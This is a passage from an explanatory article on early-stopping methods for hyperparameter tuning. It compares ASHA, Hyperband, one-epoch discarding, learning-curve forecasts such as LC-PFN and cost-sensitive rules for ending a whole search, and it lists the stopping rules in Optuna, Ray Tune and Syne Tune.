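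The benefit is greatest when training times vary. On one image task, a full run took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. With 25 workers, ASHA did significantly better on that task than the version that waits. In a test with 500 workers, ASHA found a good language model about three times as fast as Vizier, but the comparison did not test Vizier's stopping rules, which the group had to leave out because of a bug in Vizier's code at the time.

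### Hyperband against a forecast

In the Hyperband study, Li and colleagues also tested their method against Domhan's forecasts, tuning eight hyperparameters of a convolutional network on three image data sets. One competitor combined Domhan's stopping rule with SMAC, which uses earlier results to choose new configurations. Each method had enough compute for 50 full runs, and the researchers repeated every search ten times.

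| Data set | Result |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hyperband more than 10 times faster than all competitors |
| Rotated digits on image backgrounds | Hyperband 5 times faster than SMAC with forecasts |
| House numbers | SMAC with forecasts better than Hyperband |

Across the three comparisons, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search, while SMAC with forecasts was at most 7 times faster. Hyperband chose its configurations at random, so Li and colleagues gave SMAC an advantage in choosing which ones to train.

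Repeating only Hyperband's most aggressive schedule did even better. It was far ahead of every other method on CIFAR-10 and the rotated digits, and almost level with SMAC on the house numbers. On CIFAR-10, that schedule stopped its first runs after less than a third of an epoch. Domhan's rule was slower because its forecasts needed much more of the curve. The result is evidence against Domhan's forecasting method, but newer methods can forecast from much shorter partial curves.

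### Discarding after one epoch

In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single early cut is enough. They ran a random search over 200 configurations, training each for one epoch, then trained the top three for the full 100 epochs and kept the best. This took 200 + 300 = 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training every configuration to the end.

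On a ship propulsion task, both methods had similar final errors. Successive halving, Hyperband and a curve-fitting forecast also ended with similar errors. Of these three, successive halving used the fewest epochs, but still about four times as many as the one-epoch rule. The group reports similar results on three other benchmark collections, including LCBench.

The follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, was more thorough. It covered 17 data sets, four for regression and 13 for classification, all with fully connected networks. For each classification task, the researchers trained 1,000 configurations drawn from a space of 17 hyperparameters. They then compared four rules in simulated random searches of 200 configurations, ten times each, and trained the top three configurations to the end in every search:

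- a fixed number of epochs for every run, from 1 to 100
- a version of successive halving that handles one run at a time
- an MMF curve with MCMC, stopping runs at a set chance of losing to the current best, between 50% and 95%
- LC-PFN with the same levels

Each rule has a setting for how aggressively it stops runs, so the researchers plotted the results of every setting, with total epochs on one axis and final error on the other, both on logarithmic scales. A rule's score is the area of the plot that its settings match or beat, divided by the area that all four rules together match or beat. A rule scores 1 if its settings match or beat every result from the other rules.

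| Rule | Median score over the 17 data sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | 0.97 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Successive halving | 0.87 | 0.14 to 0.94 |
| MMF curve with MCMC | 0.74 | 0.18 to 0.85 |
| LC-PFN | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The fixed number of epochs scored highest on 16 of the 17 data sets, but this somewhat overstates how well it did. The researchers tried 100 settings for it, but only eight for successive halving and five for each forecasting method. The scale is also logarithmic, so cutting 2,000 epochs to 500 counts as much as cutting 20,000 to 5,000, and a rule that can use very few epochs gains a lot of area.

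The direct comparisons still favour the simple rule. Stopping runs with MMF forecasts took about a tenth of the epochs of full training, sometimes with slightly worse results. On at least five data sets, one-epoch discarding halved that number of epochs with little or no loss in performance.

LC-PFN stopped so few runs that it saved almost nothing, probably because its forecasts were too optimistic. This is surprising because Adriaensen and colleagues found two- to sixfold speedups with it on most LCBench tasks, which also use small networks on tabular data. The two studies used different configurations, curve lengths and performance measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

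For both forecasting methods, the stopping threshold made surprisingly little difference. Stopping a run when it was more likely than not to finish below the record took almost as many epochs as waiting until the predicted probability of this reached 95%. Overconfident forecasts would explain this, and the researchers suspect they are the cause. If the forecast's standard deviation is 0.03, the 50% rule stops every run forecast to finish below the record, while the 95% rule spares those forecast to finish within 0.049 of it. If an overconfident model gives a standard deviation of only 0.002, the 95% rule spares only runs forecast to finish within 0.003 of the record, and the two rules almost always lead to the same decision.

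### When one epoch is enough

One-epoch discarding works if at least one of the eventual best configurations is in the top three after the first epoch, even if the others start slowly. In the ship propulsion task, the good and bad configurations had already separated after one epoch. The order among the good ones settled after about five epochs, while the bad ones kept changing places until the end.

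The search spaces in the 2024 study also contained many very poor configurations. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 10, and on some data sets about 80% of the networks did worse than always giving the same answer. Almost any stopping rule can eliminate those. In a narrower search space, where an expert has already removed the bad settings, the remaining configurations would perform more similarly and be harder to tell apart after one epoch.

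Even in these tests, training every run for one epoch led to a significantly worse final result than other methods on at least four of the classification tasks. A developer with more compute can train every run for 5 or 10 epochs instead, and the study found that the best number of epochs depends mainly on the budget.

The rule would probably have failed on the CIFAR-10 networks that Cho and colleagues studied, where the best kind of network started badly. It also has no direct equivalent in language-model training, where a run is usually a single pass through the data. The 2024 study suggests using the loss on each batch to stop runs within the first epoch. But Bergsma's group found that the run currently ahead can be the wrong choice even much later in a language model's training.

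Egelé and colleagues knew of one earlier study with a similar baseline, and its results agreed with theirs. There seems to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison with large modern networks or newer forecasting models such as FT-PFN. The one-epoch rule is still a useful test for any new method because it is so easy to include. Adriaensen and colleagues compared LC-PFN only with full training and patience rules, so their speedups don't show whether forecasting was necessary.

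### Stopping the whole search

So far, the savings from stopping one run have paid for others. At some point, the developer may prefer to keep the best result and spend nothing more. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Transfer of Learning Curve Extrapolation*, ask the user to describe this preference as a utility function, such as

$$U(b,\tilde{y}_b) = \tilde{y}_b - \alpha b,$$

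where $\tilde{y}_b$ is the best performance after $b$ epochs of searching and $\alpha$ is the price of an epoch.

Suppose a search's utility is its best accuracy minus 0.0002 for every epoch it has run. A search that has found an accuracy of 0.90 after 100 epochs has a utility of 0.88. If it reaches 0.91 after 200 epochs, its utility drops to 0.87, because the extra epochs subtract 0.02 and the accuracy gain adds only 0.01. The earlier utility can't be recovered, because the epochs have already been run.

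Many users would struggle to say how much extra cost a gain in accuracy is worth. In their 2025 version, Lee and colleagues estimate this trade-off by showing the user pairs of outcomes, each with a cost and an accuracy, and asking which is better. In simulations, about 30 pairs were enough, as long as the user's real preferences had one of the shapes included in the software.

The search itself is a freeze-thaw search that uses forecasts to choose the run with the highest expected gain in utility, considering every possible number of further epochs. It stops altogether when

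$$\frac{\hat{U}_{\max}-U_{\text{prev}}}{\hat{U}_{\max}-\hat{U}_{\min}} > \delta_b.$$

Here $U_{\text{prev}}$ is the latest utility and $\hat{U}_{\max}$ is the highest so far. $\hat{U}_{\min}$ roughly estimates the utility in the worst case, where the search spends its full budget without improving on its first result. The left side is the share of the possible utility that the search has lost by continuing past its peak.

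The threshold $\delta_b$ rises with $p_b$, the forecast probability that the chosen run will improve on the latest utility. In a simple version, $\delta_b = p_b^{2.32}$. If the budget in the example is 300 epochs and the first result was 0.60, the worst case is 0.54 and the left side is $(0.88-0.87)/(0.88-0.54)$, or about 0.03. With a 50% chance of improvement, the threshold is 0.20 and the search continues. With a 10% chance, it is about 0.005 and the search stops.

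Lee and colleagues compared their method with eight others on tasks it had not been trained on. The table shows some of the results with a penalty of 0.0002 per epoch. Regret here is the gap between the final utility and the best utility any single configuration could have achieved, as a share of the possible range.

| Method | LCBench | TaskSet | PD1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
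| FSBO, which learns from past tasks but trains each run to the end | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| DPL, which forecasts with power laws | 0.093 | 0.075 | 0.051 |
| ASHA | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.097 |
| Random search | 0.181 | 0.223 | 0.110 |

The other methods were not designed for this goal. They chose runs without considering the resources each would use, and the researchers gave them a fixed threshold of 0.2 for ending the search.

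The 2025 version tested each component separately on PD1. Under the strongest penalty, choosing runs by expected utility reduced regret from 0.117 to 0.085, and replacing the fixed threshold with the forecast-based one reduced it further to 0.017. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the same two changes reduced regret from 0.059 to 0.045 and then to 0.009. Only the stopping rule changed in the last step, so the results are good evidence that forecasts can help decide when to end a search. But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline, because it stops the search only after a fifth of the possible utility has been lost. A patience rule for the whole search, such as stopping after 30 epochs without a new record, would have been a stronger baseline.

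The method also had trouble finding the right moment to stop when the penalty for each epoch was small. On one PD1 task, it stopped almost exactly at the peak under the three strongest penalties, but not under the two weakest. Lee and colleagues also note that real users may care about later projects or several searches at once, which the utility function leaves out.

### What tuning libraries provide

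The standard tuning libraries mostly provide rules without forecasts. The documentation for Optuna, a widely used library, lists seven:

- the median rule, and a percentile version that can be stricter or more lenient
- successive halving in its ASHA form, and Hyperband
- a threshold rule that stops runs with outlying values
- a rule based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a statistical comparison of paired results
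- a patience rule that wraps around one of the others and makes it more tolerant

Optuna's patience rule is therefore different from the traditional one. In Optuna's example, it delays the median rule instead of stopping runs by itself.

Ray's *Tune Trial Schedulers* describes Hyperband, the median rule from the Vizier paper and population-based training, which copies the weights of good runs into poor ones and then varies their hyperparameters. Ray also provides ASHA, which by default allows up to 100 training iterations, makes its first cut after one and keeps about the top quarter. If the user reports results once per epoch, most runs end after a single epoch, so the default is close to the one-epoch rule. Syne Tune includes ASHA and its model-based variant, MOBSTER.

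Developers can stop runs based on forecasts by adding a custom rule to Optuna. The rule receives the results reported so far and returns whether to stop the run, so it could use a model such as LC-PFN to decide.
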